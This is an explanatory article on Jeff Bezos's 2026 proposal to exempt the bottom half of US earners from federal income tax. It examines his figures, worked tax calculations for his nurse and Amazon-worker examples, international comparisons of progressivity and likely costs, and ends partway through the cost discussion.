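# Jeff Bezos's proposal that the bottom half of US earners pay no federal income tax

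## What Bezos proposed and which taxes it concerns

On May 20, 2026, Jeff Bezos, the founder and executive chairman of Amazon, proposed that the lower-earning half of Americans pay no federal income tax, the tax the US government charges on personal income. He was speaking live with Andrew Ross Sorkin on CNBC's *Squawk Box* from a rocket factory in Merritt Island, Florida, owned by his space company, Blue Origin. CBS News, in *Jeff Bezos says bottom half of U.S. earners should pay no federal...*, put his fortune at $279 billion, the fourth largest in the world, and noted that some Democrats were pushing for new wealth taxes on people like him.

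Bezos published no bill, paper or cost estimate for the idea. He made the proposal in part of a conversation and a few posts on the social network X, so interpreting it depends heavily on his exact words.

### The argument in the interview

Sorkin began by asking Bezos what he made of the headlines about billionaires and inequality. In CNBC's transcript (2026), Bezos describes "a tale of two economies", in which some Americans do very well and others struggle to pay for rent and groceries. He said politicians respond by picking a villain, which solves nothing. He preferred the "five whys" method he uses at Amazon, which involves repeatedly asking why a problem happened until you find the root cause, then fixing that cause.

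On whether he had a plan, Bezos said he had "some ideas" and "some places to start". He began with a nurse in Queens, New York City, who makes $75,000 a year and, by his account, pays more than $12,000 of it in taxes. He wanted her to pay none at all, and confirmed this when Sorkin asked.

Bezos said the bottom half of earners pay only 3 percent of the taxes, a small amount for the government, while $1,000 a month would mean a lot to the nurse. "We can find 3 percent," he said, arguing that Washington should be sending her an apology instead of taking her money.

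Sorkin then asked whether Bezos should pay more to cover the loss. Bezos called that a valid policy debate but said the country has a spending problem, not a revenue problem. As evidence, he said the New York City school system spends $44,000 per student without getting better results than cities that spend less. He later added that an Amazon finance chief could find 3 percent in the federal budget "on a Tuesday afternoon". He used this figure interchangeably with 3 percent of the taxes, although the two sums differ. He also cited a second worker, an entry-level Amazon employee in Queens who earns $23 an hour, or about $52,000 a year, and who, he said, pays more than $10,000 in taxes.

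Near the end of the tax discussion, Bezos explained why he wanted zero tax rather than a big cut, starting with his family history. His father arrived from Cuba alone at 16, and his mother had him at 17, while she was in high school. He wanted people who are struggling now to have the same chance to work their way up, and thought eliminating their tax bill would help. "I don't want to reduce it," he said. "I want to eliminate it." He said zero is a better number than a dollar and compared it with Amazon's free shipping. This retail argument may well be right about how people react to a price of zero, but Bezos gave no other reason for preferring zero to, say, a 90 percent cut.

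Bezos did not base the proposal on artificial intelligence. Sorkin raised the fear of AI as the tax discussion was ending, but the two men returned to it only after several other topics. Bezos then predicted that AI would bring large productivity gains, falling prices and a shortage of workers. He did not say that those gains would pay for the tax cut, which he proposed to fund by cutting waste. The two subjects came up together only once, when Sorkin mentioned universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work, and Bezos replied that the government should stop taxing the nurse instead.

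### What he left out

Bezos's biggest omission was that he never said "income tax" in the interview. He said "taxes" and "tax bill", and he wanted the nurse to pay no taxes at all. Reporters narrowed this to the federal income tax because, as CBS News explained, the 3 percent is a share of federal income taxes. His remark about sending money to Washington also points to a federal tax. But the $12,000 he gave for the nurse is more than a single person on her salary owes in federal income tax, so he seems to have had other taxes in mind for part of the argument. The narrow reading is still the sensible one, though it makes the proposal much smaller than "not pay taxes" suggests.

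He did not name an income limit either. When Sorkin said on air that he did not know what the number was going to be, Bezos did not supply one. If "the bottom half" has its usual statistical meaning, the cutoff in 2023 was $53,801, according to Tax Foundation data cited by CBS News. (The Tax Foundation is a think tank that publishes yearly summaries of income tax returns.) The Amazon employee on $52,000 falls just below that cutoff, but the nurse, Bezos's main example, earns over $21,000 more than it.

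Williams (2026), in *Jeff Bezos Wants to Eliminate Income Taxes for Half of America*, reported a proposal to end federal income tax for Americans earning $75,000 or less. Bezos set no such limit; $75,000 is the nurse's salary. The two versions differ greatly because a $75,000 limit would also exempt people earning between roughly $54,000 and $75,000, who owe more tax per person than those earning less.

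Bezos also did not say whether he would treat a married couple as two earners or one household, or whether children would count. Fortune (2026) wrote that the idea would reach roughly 76 million households, but the underlying statistics count tax returns, and a married couple usually files one return. Two single people who earn $30,000 each are both in the bottom half, but if they marry and file jointly, their $60,000 return is in the top half.

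He also did not say what a person who earns one dollar over the limit would owe, when the change would start, or what Congress would alter in the tax code. The American Bazaar (2026) noted at the time that he offered no details on how lawmakers might enact the idea. Such omissions are not unusual in a remark on morning television. Senator Cory Booker's Keep Your Pay Act, a bill from the same season, is more specific. CBS News reported that it would eliminate taxes on the first $75,000 for couples who file jointly. That is enough detail to estimate the cost, while Bezos's idea would need several more decisions first.

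### After the interview

Bezos continued to promote the proposal on X for about a week. On May 20 he wrote, in a post reproduced by Townhall (2026), that the United States already has the most progressive tax system in the world and could make it more so "by zeroing out taxes on the bottom half". He repeated that the revenue was small and that the money was very meaningful to the people concerned. ThePrint's *Billionaire Jeff Bezos says 'stop taxing the poor'* (2026) quoted another post: "The important part is zeroing out taxes on the bottom half." He added that no way of getting money to people works better than leaving it with them in the first place.

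On May 21 Bezos joined an argument about his own taxes, but he added nothing to his proposal. Robert Reich, labor secretary under President Clinton, had posted that Bezos paid an effective rate of 0.98 percent from 2014 to 2018. Bezos shared another X user's rebuttal and urged people to read it, according to 2paragraphs' *Jeff Bezos Reacts to Robert Reich, Says Tax Rate "Should Be Zero"* (2026).

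In a late May post, Bezos endorsed a proposal by New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, for a city Commission on Government Efficiency. The American Bazaar reported that he said government savings could help "zero out taxes on the bottom half of earners". This fits what he had told Sorkin about waste. New York could use savings in its own budget to cut the city's income tax, but those savings would not replace revenue that the federal government gave up. Bezos may have widened his idea to include city taxes, but it seems more likely that he was speaking loosely about government in general.

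Sorkin also asked whether Bezos planned to go to Washington to advocate for the idea, and Bezos said, "I'm certainly going to advocate for this." He added that he had worked with every president since Bill Clinton and hoped to work with the next couple, "if they'll have me". IBTimes UK, in *Billionaire Jeff Bezos Says Bottom 50% Should Pay Zero Income Tax*, described this as a plan to take the case directly to Trump, which goes beyond his answer. The inference is natural because Sorkin had just asked about Bezos's relationship with Trump, but Bezos did not promise a meeting or name any official.

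Neither Trump nor the Treasury appears to have replied publicly. Mamdani, the officeholder who did reply, addressed a different claim. Bezos had told Sorkin that doubling his own taxes would not help a teacher in Queens, and Mamdani wrote that he knew a few teachers in Queens "who would beg to differ".

There is also no good evidence that Bezos has renewed the proposal since. In October 2026 he gave Fox News a long interview, which *Jeff Bezos reveals his vision for America's next frontier* (Price, 2026) presented as a conversation about the moon, AI and orbital data centers. *Jeff Bezos says people have been 'incorrectly' taught that success is a villain* (Fore, 2026) covered the same interview for Fortune and mentioned the tax idea only as something Bezos had told CNBC in May. On November 11 a popular X account posted that Bezos wants the bottom half to pay zero taxes, and *Jeff Bezos wants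 the bottom 50% of American earners to pay ZERO taxes* (Mark, 2026) repeated this as news. The post repeats the nurse example and the 3 percent figure and mentions no new interview, so it is almost certainly recirculating the May remarks.

Reports conflict on which of Bezos's comments Musk praised. ThePrint reported that Musk reposted the tax comments with the word "Bravo", and IBTimes UK also treated "Bravo" as support for the tax idea. People Matters' *Jeff Bezos calls for zero income tax on lower earners* links Musk's support to the tax in its headline, but its text attaches "Bravo Jeff Bezos!" to another part of the interview, where Bezos said that his companies would do more for civilization than his charitable giving. The American Bazaar reported that Musk answered that remark with "True".

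Musk's "True" was a response to the defense of for-profit companies, but reports differ on what "Bravo" referred to. ThePrint's version is the most specific about the tax, but its article also credits the 3 percent figure to Sorkin, when Bezos introduced it, so it is not a very reliable way to settle the question. Even if "Bravo" referred to the tax proposal, Musk's reported contribution is one word. None of these outlets quotes him on who should be exempt or who should make up the revenue, so calling him a backer of the plan would overstate the evidence.

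### Which taxes Americans pay

American workers normally pay two federal taxes on their wages and, in most states, at least one state tax. Bezos's 3 percent figure concerns only the federal income tax.

To calculate federal income tax, a taxpayer adds up the year's income and subtracts certain adjustments, such as some retirement contributions and student loan interest. The result is adjusted gross income, or AGI, which the Tax Foundation uses to rank taxpayers and find the bottom half. The taxpayer then subtracts the standard deduction, which for 2026 is $16,100 for a single person and $32,200 for a married couple filing together. People with large deductible expenses can subtract those instead. The remainder is taxable income, which is taxed in brackets. A single person pays 10 percent on the first $12,400, 12 percent on the part from there to $50,400, and rates rising from 22 to 37 percent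 on income above that. Each rate applies only to the income inside its bracket, so moving up a bracket never raises the tax on the income below it.

A single worker with $40,000 in wages, no other income and no children has $23,900 in taxable income after the standard deduction. The tax is $1,240 on the first $12,400 of that and $1,380 on the other $11,500, for a total of $2,620. The average tax rate, meaning tax divided by income, is about 6.6 percent. The marginal rate, the share of one more dollar that would go to tax, is 12 percent. People often mistake the marginal rate for the average rate, which makes the tax bill look larger than it is.

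The federal income tax is progressive, meaning that its average rate rises with income. In 2023, the bottom half of taxpayers paid an average rate of 3.7 percent and the top 1 percent paid 26.3 percent, according to CBS News.

Credits are applied last and reduce the tax itself, dollar for dollar. Some are refundable, which means the government pays out in cash any amount that exceeds the tax. A married couple with one young child and the same $40,000 in earnings has a larger standard deduction, which leaves $7,800 taxed at 10 percent, so they owe $780 before credits. The $2,200 child tax credit cancels that, and the government pays them the remaining $1,420. The earned income tax credit, another refundable credit for low-paid workers, adds about $3,000, bringing their federal income tax to roughly minus $4,400.

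Families like this one are common. InvestmentNews' *Bezos calls for zero income tax on bottom half of earners* cites Erica York of the Tax Foundation, who told CNBC that, after refundable credits, the bottom 40 percent of households already pay no net federal income tax on average. An exemption would not lower the couple's tax, which is already negative. If Congress instead set everyone's tax in the bottom half at exactly zero, the couple would lose $4,400, while the single worker would gain $2,620.

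The second federal tax on wages is the payroll tax, which funds Social Security (mainly pensions) and Medicare (health insurance, mainly for people over 65). It often appears on payslips as FICA, after the law that created it. Workers pay 7.65 percent of their wages and employers pay the same again, though most economists think the employer's half ends up lowering wages. The payroll tax has no standard deduction, so it applies from the first dollar. The Social Security part, which is most of the tax, applies only to the first $184,500 of wages in 2026, so very high earners pay a smaller share of their wages.

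A worker earning $40,000 pays $3,060 as their own share of payroll taxes. That is more than the single worker's entire income tax, and the couple pay it too. The economist Paul Krugman, whom the website 2paragraphs quoted objecting to Bezos's numbers, says that about 80 percent of Americans pay more in payroll taxes than in income taxes. On the narrow reading, Bezos's proposal would leave payroll taxes unchanged. Williams made the same point to readers who might expect a tax-free paycheck.

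The proposal would also leave state and local taxes in place. Most states tax wages, though a few, including Florida and Texas, do not. New York State and New York City both tax income, so the nurse in Queens pays income tax to the federal, state and city governments. State and local governments also collect sales and property taxes. Krugman notes that the rich usually bear a lighter burden from state and local taxes than working-class and middle-class people do.

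The federal government collected a little over $5 trillion in fiscal year 2025. About half came from the individual income tax, about a third from payroll taxes and a little under a tenth from the corporate income tax. The rest came from customs duties, excise taxes on goods such as fuel and alcohol, the estate tax and smaller sources. Any given percentage of individual income tax revenue is therefore about half that percentage of total federal revenue.

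## Do the bottom half pay 3 percent of taxes?

Bezos told Sorkin that the top 1 percent of taxpayers pay "40 percent of all the tax revenue" and the bottom half only 3 percent. Both numbers are about right for the federal income tax but wrong for taxes in general. The bottom half pay roughly 11 percent of federal, state and local taxes combined, and the top 1 percent pay about 24 percent.

### The federal income tax figures

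The numbers come from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which publishes yearly totals for taxpayers ranked by AGI. According to York and Kraschel's *Summary of the Latest Federal Income Tax Data, Tax Year 2023*, for the Tax Foundation, Americans filed 153.1 million returns for 2023 and paid $2.14 trillion in income tax. The bottom half, with AGI below $53,801, had 12.3 percent of the income and paid 3.3 percent of the tax. They paid an average of $913 per return, or 3.7 percent of their income. The top 1 percent, with AGI of at least $675,602, had 20.6 percent of the income and paid 38.4 percent of the tax, or about $538,000 per return.

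The 40 percent figure is slightly high for 2023, when the share was 38.4 percent, though anyone speaking from memory could reasonably round up. It fits 2022, when the share was 40.4 percent. The share varies because rich people's income depends heavily on when they sell investments. *Who Pays Income Taxes?* (Brady 2026) puts it at 45.8 percent for 2021, a boom year for capital gains (profits from selling assets). The IRS normally releases these figures in late fall or early winter, but the 2025 government shutdown delayed the 2023 data, and no figures for 2024 appear to be out yet.

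A group's share of the tax depends on how much it earns and on its tax rate. If everyone had paid the same percentage of AGI in 2023, the top 1 percent would still have paid 20.6 percent of the tax and the bottom half 12.3 percent. The top 1 percent's share can therefore rise without an increase in its tax rate. Watson and Kraschel report in *After Pandemic Relief Ended, CBO Shows Federal Taxes Remained Progressive in 2022* that the top 1 percent's share of all federal taxes rose from 14.1 percent in 1979 to 27.3 percent in 2022. Its share of income rose by almost the same proportion, from 9 to 17.8 percent.

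### Who is in the bottom half

The IRS ranks tax returns by AGI, so the bottom half includes some people who are neither poor nor working. Retirees are the clearest example, because AGI leaves out most Social Security income. A retired couple with $45,000 in Social Security and a $15,000 pension have $60,000 to live on, but their AGI is under $18,000, which puts them well inside the bottom half. They may also own their house outright.

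The ranking also includes some students, but not those whose parents claim them, because York and Kraschel's table excludes dependents' returns. A student who supports herself is included, as is a graduate who starts a $90,000 job in September and earns $30,000 by the end of the year. Business owners with large losses can rank at the very bottom because the table includes returns with negative AGI. The table leaves out people who don't file a return.

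These points don't make the 3 percent figure wrong, but they do mean that "the bottom half" only loosely matches the struggling workers Bezos described.

### Households that owe no income tax

The 3 percent figure is too high in one respect. When refundable credits push a family's income tax below zero, the IRS counts it as zero in these figures, because the White House budget office classifies the cash payment as spending. York and Kraschel say this overstates the tax burden of the bottom half. The couple with one child and $40,000 in earnings, who receive about $4,400 from the government, would appear in the table as paying nothing.

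The U.S. Treasury's *Distribution of Families, Cash Income, and Federal Taxes under 2024 Current Law* subtracts the credits in full. It ranks families by income adjusted for family size, so its bottom half is not quite the same group. The rows for the bottom half add up to about $131 billion more received through the income tax than paid. Each of the four lowest tenths receives more than it pays, and the next tenth pays a little.

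The Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) similarly found that the lowest-earning fifth of households had an average income tax rate of minus 10 percent. Their refundable credits, which include subsidies for health insurance, were worth 12 percent of their income.

In this sense, as York told CNBC, the bottom 40 percent of households pay no net income tax on average, though some of them owe tax.

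The Tax Policy Center's *Who Will Pay No Federal Individual Income Tax in 2025?* estimates that 40 percent of all households, across all income levels, would owe no federal income tax that year. Many are families with children or older people on fixed incomes. But about 30 percent of the households owing nothing have incomes of $75,000 or more, counting government benefits and employer health insurance. Even in the top tenth, nearly 7 percent of households owe nothing, because of large deductions, business losses or untaxed income such as municipal bond interest. The roughly 76 million households that owe nothing are easy to confuse with the 76.5 million returns in the bottom half, but they are a different group.

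The IRS count of people who owe nothing is lower than the Tax Policy Center's. Brady reports 49 million returns with no tax due in 2023, or 30.5 percent of all returns. Most of the difference is probably people who do not file, whom the Tax Policy Center includes.

Wolfe (2026) overstated the case in *Bankrolling the Nation*, a column for the libertarian magazine Reason, by taking the 40 percent figure to mean that Bezos's goal has nearly been met ("We're already basically there"). About 70 percent of the 49 million returns, or roughly 34 million, had incomes up to $50,000. That is less than half of the returns in the bottom half. The other 42 million or so paid the whole $69.9 billion that the IRS attributes to the group, or around $1,650 each. (This is approximate, since the 49 million seem to include dependents' returns that the ranking leaves out.) The $913 average combines those 42 million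 with a slightly smaller group that paid nothing.

### Counting every tax

The website EconoFact checked the claim that the bottom half contribute 3 percent of all taxes and concluded "No". Its *Do the bottom half of workers in the U.S. contribute 3%* (2026) cites an estimate that the bottom 60 percent paid 16.4 percent of all taxes in 2024. That is a larger group than the bottom 50 percent Bezos was talking about.

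*Who Pays Taxes in America in 2024* (Wamhoff 2024), from the left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, covers virtually all federal, state and local taxes. It estimates that the two lowest fifths together pay 6.3 percent of these taxes and the middle fifth pays 10.1 percent. If the poorer half of the middle fifth pays a bit under half of that group's tax, the bottom 50 percent pay about 11 percent of all taxes, on roughly 14 percent of income. State and local taxes account for much of the difference from Bezos's 3 percent figure. They take 13.5 percent of the poorest fifth's income and 9.2 percent of the top 1 percent's.

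Krugman wrote in *Bezos, Backlash and Zombies* that Bezos's numbers "aren't remotely right" unless he meant only federal income taxes. Gabriel Zucman, an economist at the Paris School of Economics who campaigns for wealth taxes, called the claim misleading because it "captures just one tax", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

They are right about taxes as a whole, but the 3 percent figure is close if you count only federal taxes. In the Treasury table, the bottom half pay about 4 percent of all federal taxes, including payroll, corporate and excise taxes. The bottom half pay $272 billion in payroll taxes, counting the employer's share, but receive $131 billion through the income tax, which offsets nearly half of that.

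This result depends on treating refundable credits as negative taxes. Bezos's 3 percent comes from IRS data in which the cash payments from those credits count as spending. Comparing the bottom half's share of income tax with its share of all federal taxes must use the same method for both. With the method behind the 3 percent figure, combining the IRS and Treasury data gives the bottom half a share of roughly 8 percent of all federal taxes.

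| Taxes counted | Paid by bottom half | Paid by top 1 percent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal income tax, cash credits treated as spending | 3.3% | 38.4% | York and Kraschel |
| Federal income tax, all credits subtracted | −5.6% | 44.4% | U.S. Treasury |
| Payroll taxes | 16.9% | 6.4% | U.S. Treasury |
| All federal taxes, all credits subtracted | 4.1% | 30.7% | U.S. Treasury |
| All federal, state and local taxes | about 11% | 23.9% | Wamhoff |

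Bezos's defenders reply that the system is still progressive, and for federal taxes the evidence clearly supports them. Reason's *Jeff Bezos Is Right* cites Treasury data showing that the top 10 percent have 45.7 percent of income and pay 61.3 percent of federal taxes. (The article also claims that the wealthy pay almost all payroll taxes, which is wrong. In the Treasury table the top tenth pay about a third.)

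Congressional Budget Office data for 2022 lead to the same conclusion. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower deficits, reports from these data that the average federal tax rate was 1.4 percent for the lowest fifth of households and 25.9 percent for the highest fifth. Watson and Kraschel give a rate of 31.5 percent for the top 1 percent. Payroll taxes take a larger share of income from the lowest fifth (9.5 percent) than from the highest (6.1 percent), but the income tax more than offsets this difference.

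Wamhoff calls the whole tax system, including state and local taxes, "just barely progressive". By his own numbers it is more progressive than that, since the total rate doubles from 17.1 percent for the poorest fifth to 34.8 percent for the top 1 percent. His description fits better from the middle upwards, where the rate rises only from 26.4 percent for the middle fifth to 28.8 percent for people just below the top 5 percent.

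His figures also differ from the Congressional Budget Office's because he counts more income at the top, including income hidden from the IRS and profits that companies have not paid out. He calculates that using the budget office's methods would raise his estimate of the top 1 percent's federal tax rate from 25.5 to 31.2 percent. Neither source counts gains on assets that people still hold. Counting them would lower the measured tax rates of the very rich.

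All these estimates predate the tariffs of 2025. *TPC Shows Who Pays Trump Administration's Tariffs* (Holtzblatt, McClelland and Wong) projected that the tariffs in place in December 2025 would add an average of $2,100 to a family's federal taxes in 2026. Tariffs take a larger share of income from poorer families. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy estimates that the tariff and tax changes of 2025 together raise taxes on average for the bottom 95 percent of earners and reduce them for the top 5 percent. The bottom half's share of all taxes is therefore probably a little higher now than in 2024.

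### Is it the most progressive tax system in the world?

Bezos also claimed that the United States has the most progressive tax system in the world. That claim goes back at least to 2008, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, compared how heavily taxes fell on higher earners in its member states. The United States came first, and the Tax Foundation publicized the result just before that year's presidential election.

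The data were from the mid-2000s and covered income taxes and workers' social security contributions. They left out sales taxes and value-added taxes, which European governments use much more than the United States does. The ranking also partly reflected inequality, because the rich pay a larger share of taxes wherever they earn a larger share of income.

A more recent index from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, also ranked the United States first, among 33 OECD countries, according to the Tax Foundation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that the index scores some states and provinces separately, with California first and Texas fourth, and that the US score is a simple average of its most and least progressive states. Texas has no state income tax, so its score reflects the federal income tax alone. Its fourth place is good evidence that the federal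 income tax is steeply progressive by international standards, but it is little evidence about sales taxes.

Econofact compared taxes on wages across the OECD and found that the US system is much more progressive than most for families with children, because of the credits they receive. It also noted that looking only at wage taxes can overstate how progressive a system is, since very wealthy households get much of their income from other sources.

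A very progressive tax may do little to reduce inequality, because its effect also depends on how much money it raises and who receives that money. Suppose one person earns $20,000 and another earns $100,000. If the government taxes only the richer person, at 5 percent, and gives the money to the poorer one, they end up with $25,000 and $95,000. If it instead taxes both at a flat 30 percent and splits the proceeds equally, they end up with $32,000 and $88,000. The second policy narrows the gap more, even though its tax is far less progressive.

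The 2008 OECD report found that the United States did less to reduce inequality through taxes and benefits combined than every other country examined except Korea, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *What Do OECD Data Really Show About US Taxes and Reducing Inequality*. The center, a left-leaning think tank, accuses people who cite only the tax ranking of cherry-picking.

Blanchet, Chancel and Gethin (2022), in *Why Is Europe More Equal than the United States?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They included sales taxes and benefits in kind, such as health care, and found that poorer Americans gain a larger share of national income from redistribution than poorer people do anywhere in Europe. According to their 2017 figures, as quoted by the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, which advocates low taxes, the bottom half of Americans gained a net 6 percent of national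 income from taxes and transfers, compared with about 4 percent in Western and Northern Europe. They attribute Europe's greater equality to incomes that are more equal before redistribution.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as redistribution. *The Trouble with Analyzing Redistribution* (2022), from the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, objects that Blanchet and his coauthors count old-age, disability and unemployment benefits as pretax income. Those programs are a large part of European welfare states, so this choice leaves much of Europe's redistribution out of the comparison.

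Counting health care makes the United States look more redistributive. The Congressional Budget Office values Medicaid and the related children's program, which provide health coverage to people on low incomes, at 48 percent of the lowest fifth's income before such benefits and taxes. Medicaid helps families, but they cannot use it to pay rent. The study seriously challenges the idea that America redistributes little, though its result depends too much on these choices to settle the matter.

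Bezos could accurately have said that the United States has one of the most progressive income taxes among rich countries. None of these international comparisons covers the whole world, and those that rank the United States first for progressivity leave out important taxes. The Center for Freedom and Prosperity, which is sympathetic to the claim, says that the American rich do not pay unusually high taxes by international standards, and attributes the US ranking to low taxes on everyone else.

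## The nurse in Queens, worked through

Bezos's nurse pays more tax than he said. A single nurse living in Queens with no children and a $75,000 salary owes about $19,100 in federal, state and city taxes on her wages in 2026. Only $7,670 of that is federal income tax, and she would still owe it under an exemption for the bottom half because she earns too much to qualify.

### Her tax bill for 2026

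These sums apply if she has no income besides her wages, takes the standard deduction and puts nothing into a pre-tax retirement or health plan.

The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025) lists the inflation-adjusted federal thresholds for 2026. The $16,100 standard deduction leaves her with $58,900 of taxable income. She pays 10 percent on the first $12,400 ($1,240), 12 percent on the next $38,000 ($4,560) and 22 percent on the last $8,500 ($1,870). The total is $7,670, or 10.2 percent of her salary.

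Payroll tax takes another $5,738, or 7.65 percent of her full salary, at the rates listed in the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*. That brings her federal total to about $13,400.

New York State lets a single person deduct only $8,000, so it taxes $67,000 of her salary. She owes $586 on the first $13,900 and 5.4 percent on the rest, for a total of $3,453. New York City taxes the same $67,000 at about 3.1 to 3.9 percent, which comes to $2,472 before subtracting $209 in school tax credits for city residents.

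The table compares her taxes with those of Bezos's other example, an Amazon worker earning $52,000, calculated the same way and rounded to the nearest $10.

| Tax | Nurse, $75,000 | Amazon worker, $52,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal income tax | $7,670 | $4,060 |
| Payroll tax, worker's share | $5,740 | $3,980 |
| New York State income tax | $3,450 | $2,210 |
| New York City income tax, after credits | $2,260 | $1,430 |
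| Total | $19,120 | $11,680 |

The nurse pays more than $12,000 in total taxes, as Bezos said, though his figure is rather low. Wolfe called it debatable, which is fair only if Bezos meant the federal income tax alone. Bezos did not explain his calculation, as Fortune pointed out, and two combinations of taxes fit. Her federal income and payroll taxes add up to about $13,400, and so do her federal, state and city income taxes without the payroll tax. If she paid $4,000 a year in pre-tax health premiums, either total would drop to roughly $12,200. The first combination better matches his complaint about the nurse sending money to Washington.

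Wolfe also objected that the nurse is imaginary, since registered nurses in the New York area earn about $96,000 on average. A single nurse earning that much would owe about $12,300 in federal income tax alone, so Bezos's figure would have been about right for her, but she would be even further above the bottom half. A $75,000 salary is still plausible for a nurse, because licensed practical nurses, who train for less time, generally earn less than registered nurses.

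### What an exemption would do for her

The 2023 cutoff of about $54,000 has probably risen with wages since, but it would have to be 39 percent higher to reach $75,000. She could get her adjusted gross income under the 2023 cutoff by putting more than $21,000 a year into a pre-tax retirement plan, but that would be hard for someone Bezos described as needing help with rent and groceries.

Some press coverage missed that the nurse earns too much to qualify. The Miami Herald's *Jeff Bezos sends stunning message to American workers on income tax* gave the $54,000 figure but told her story without mentioning this. It also called a nurse keeping an extra $1,000 a month "a genuinely compelling image".

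If Congress set the limit high enough to include her, she would save $7,670 a year, or about $640 a month. The headline of an August article, *Jeff Bezos wants the bottom half of earners to pay zero* (Fore, 2026), attributes to Bezos the claim that nurses on $75,000 "should save $12K a year". That overstates her income tax savings by more than half. She would still pay about $11,450 a year in payroll, state and city taxes, close to the amount Bezos originally complained about.

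### The Amazon worker

The Amazon worker is a better example, because $52,000 is below the 2023 cutoff. Bezos told CNBC that $23 an hour "works out to be like $52,000 a year", but at 40 hours a week for 52 weeks, it comes to $47,840. To reach $52,000, the worker would need $25 an hour, or a bit over two hours of overtime a week at time and a half.

Bezos said the nurse pays more than $10,000 in taxes. On an income of $52,000, federal income tax is $4,060 and payroll tax is $3,978, about $8,040 in all, so he cannot have been counting federal taxes alone. Adding city tax brings the total to only about $9,500. The total passes $10,000 only if it includes both payroll tax and state income tax. On the more realistic income of $47,840, it passes $10,000 only if all four taxes are counted, which come to about $10,500.

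This makes the nurse's figure look odd. If Bezos had counted federal, payroll and state taxes for her as well, he would have arrived at nearly $16,900, and more with city tax. Either he counted different taxes for the two workers or he used "more than" very loosely. The mismatch looks like carelessness, since the larger number would have helped his case more.

An exemption for the bottom half would save the Amazon worker $4,060 a year, or $338 a month, which is significant for someone paying rent in Queens. But that is only about 40 percent of the $10,000 that Bezos said was absurd to charge, and the worker would still owe around $7,600 in other taxes.

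### Parents and couples

Both examples so far are single people without children, who pay more federal income tax at a given salary than almost anyone else. Having children would lower their tax a great deal.

If the nurse is a single parent with two children under 17, she files as a "head of household", which gives her a larger standard deduction of $24,150 and wider low-rate brackets. Her tax before credits is $5,748. Two child tax credits of $2,200 each cut it to $1,348. She earns too much for the earned income tax credit, which for a single parent of two ends at $58,629. Abolishing her federal income tax would therefore save her $112 a month.

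If she is instead married with no children and her husband has no income, the couple's $32,200 deduction leaves $42,800 taxable and they owe $4,640. With two children, they owe $240.

The next table applies the same rules to several households, each with one earner. A minus sign means that the government pays the family.

| Household | Owes no federal income tax up to about | Tax on $52,000 | Tax on $75,000 |
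|---|---|---|---|
| Single, no children | $17,600 | $4,060 | $7,670 |
| Married, no children | $32,200 | $1,980 | $4,640 |
| Single parent, one child | $49,000 | $790 | $3,550 |
| Single parent, two children | $63,800 | −$2,810 | $1,350 |
| Married, two children | $73,000 | −$5,350 | $240 |

Both types of family with two children already owe nothing until their income is well above the $54,000 line, so Bezos's exemption for the bottom half would not lower their tax. He justified the proposal partly with the story of his mother, who had him at 17, but a single mother with one child today owes no federal income tax until she earns about $49,000.

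Among ordinary wage earners in the bottom half, single people without children who earn just under the cutoff would save the most. Someone with wages of $53,800 would save about $4,280. Some of these people are surely struggling, but others are 24-year-olds in their first office job.

The $913 average income tax bill for the bottom half obscures this spread. The Amazon worker would save more than four times that amount, while the parents of two on the same wage would save nothing. The proposal would give some people in the group a fairly large tax cut and tens of millions of others nothing, so treating $913 as the typical benefit would wrongly suggest a small tax cut for everyone in the group. The average doesn't cover the nurse, whose tax return isn't in the bottom half.

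Many nurses are married to someone who also works, and the proposal could penalize these couples for being married. If the nurse married the Amazon worker, they would owe $10,880 under current law on their joint income of $127,000, which is $850 less than they would owe as two single people. If returns in the bottom half were exempt, the Amazon worker would owe nothing while single and the nurse would owe $7,670. As a married couple, they would still owe the full $10,880, because their joint income is far above the cutoff. Marrying would therefore cost them $3,210 a year, unless Congress wrote the exemption to avoid this.

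### If Bezos meant every tax

Bezos may have used "the bottom half" loosely to mean workers on modest pay, and "taxes" to mean everything taken out of their wages. He did say that the nurse should pay no taxes "at all". On this more charitable reading, both of his dollar figures are correct, if understated, and it no longer matters that the nurse earns more than the median. This is probably the best guess at what he had in mind when he picked the examples.

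The 3 percent figure then doesn't measure the plan's cost. The bottom half pays about 11 percent of all taxes, and a plan that included the nurse would also have to exempt many people in the top half of earners. The nurse's $12,000 and the 3 percent figure therefore belong to different proposals.

Freeing her from every tax on her wages would also take more than one law, because Congress controls only about $13,400 of the $19,100 she pays. The payroll tax is harder to abolish than the federal income tax, because the government uses a worker's taxed earnings to calculate her Social Security pension. Congress would have to keep crediting her wages toward that pension and use other revenue to replace what the Social Security and Medicare funds lost. It did this on a smaller scale in 2011 and 2012, when it cut workers' Social Security tax rate by two percentage points and reimbursed the trust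 funds from general revenue. Cancelling her whole share would be a cut nearly four times as large. Her employer would still pay its own share of $5,738.

The other $5,700 is up to the New York state legislature, which also has the final say over the city's income tax. The city's existing "income tax elimination credit" is for low-income families with dependents, so a childless nurse gets nothing from it. The legislature is also cutting state income tax, but very gradually. The tax law published by the New York State Senate lowers the main rate on her income from 5.5 percent in 2025 to 5.4 percent in 2026 and 5.3 percent in 2027. Each cut saves her about $67 a year.

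## How an exemption could be written and what it would cost

Exempting the bottom half of tax returns from federal income tax would cost at least $70 billion a year. A law written so that a small raise couldn't leave someone with less money after tax would cost more, from around $100 billion to over $400 billion a year, mainly because it would also cut taxes for many people in the top half. Two Democratic bills before Congress would do roughly what Bezos wants, and both go further than his proposal.

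### The lowest plausible cost

For 2023, filers in the bottom half submitted 76.5 million returns and paid an average of $913 per return. Exempting them would cost about $70 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of federal revenue. Wage growth since 2023 raises that estimate, while the 2025 tax law lowers it because it already cut some of these filers' taxes.

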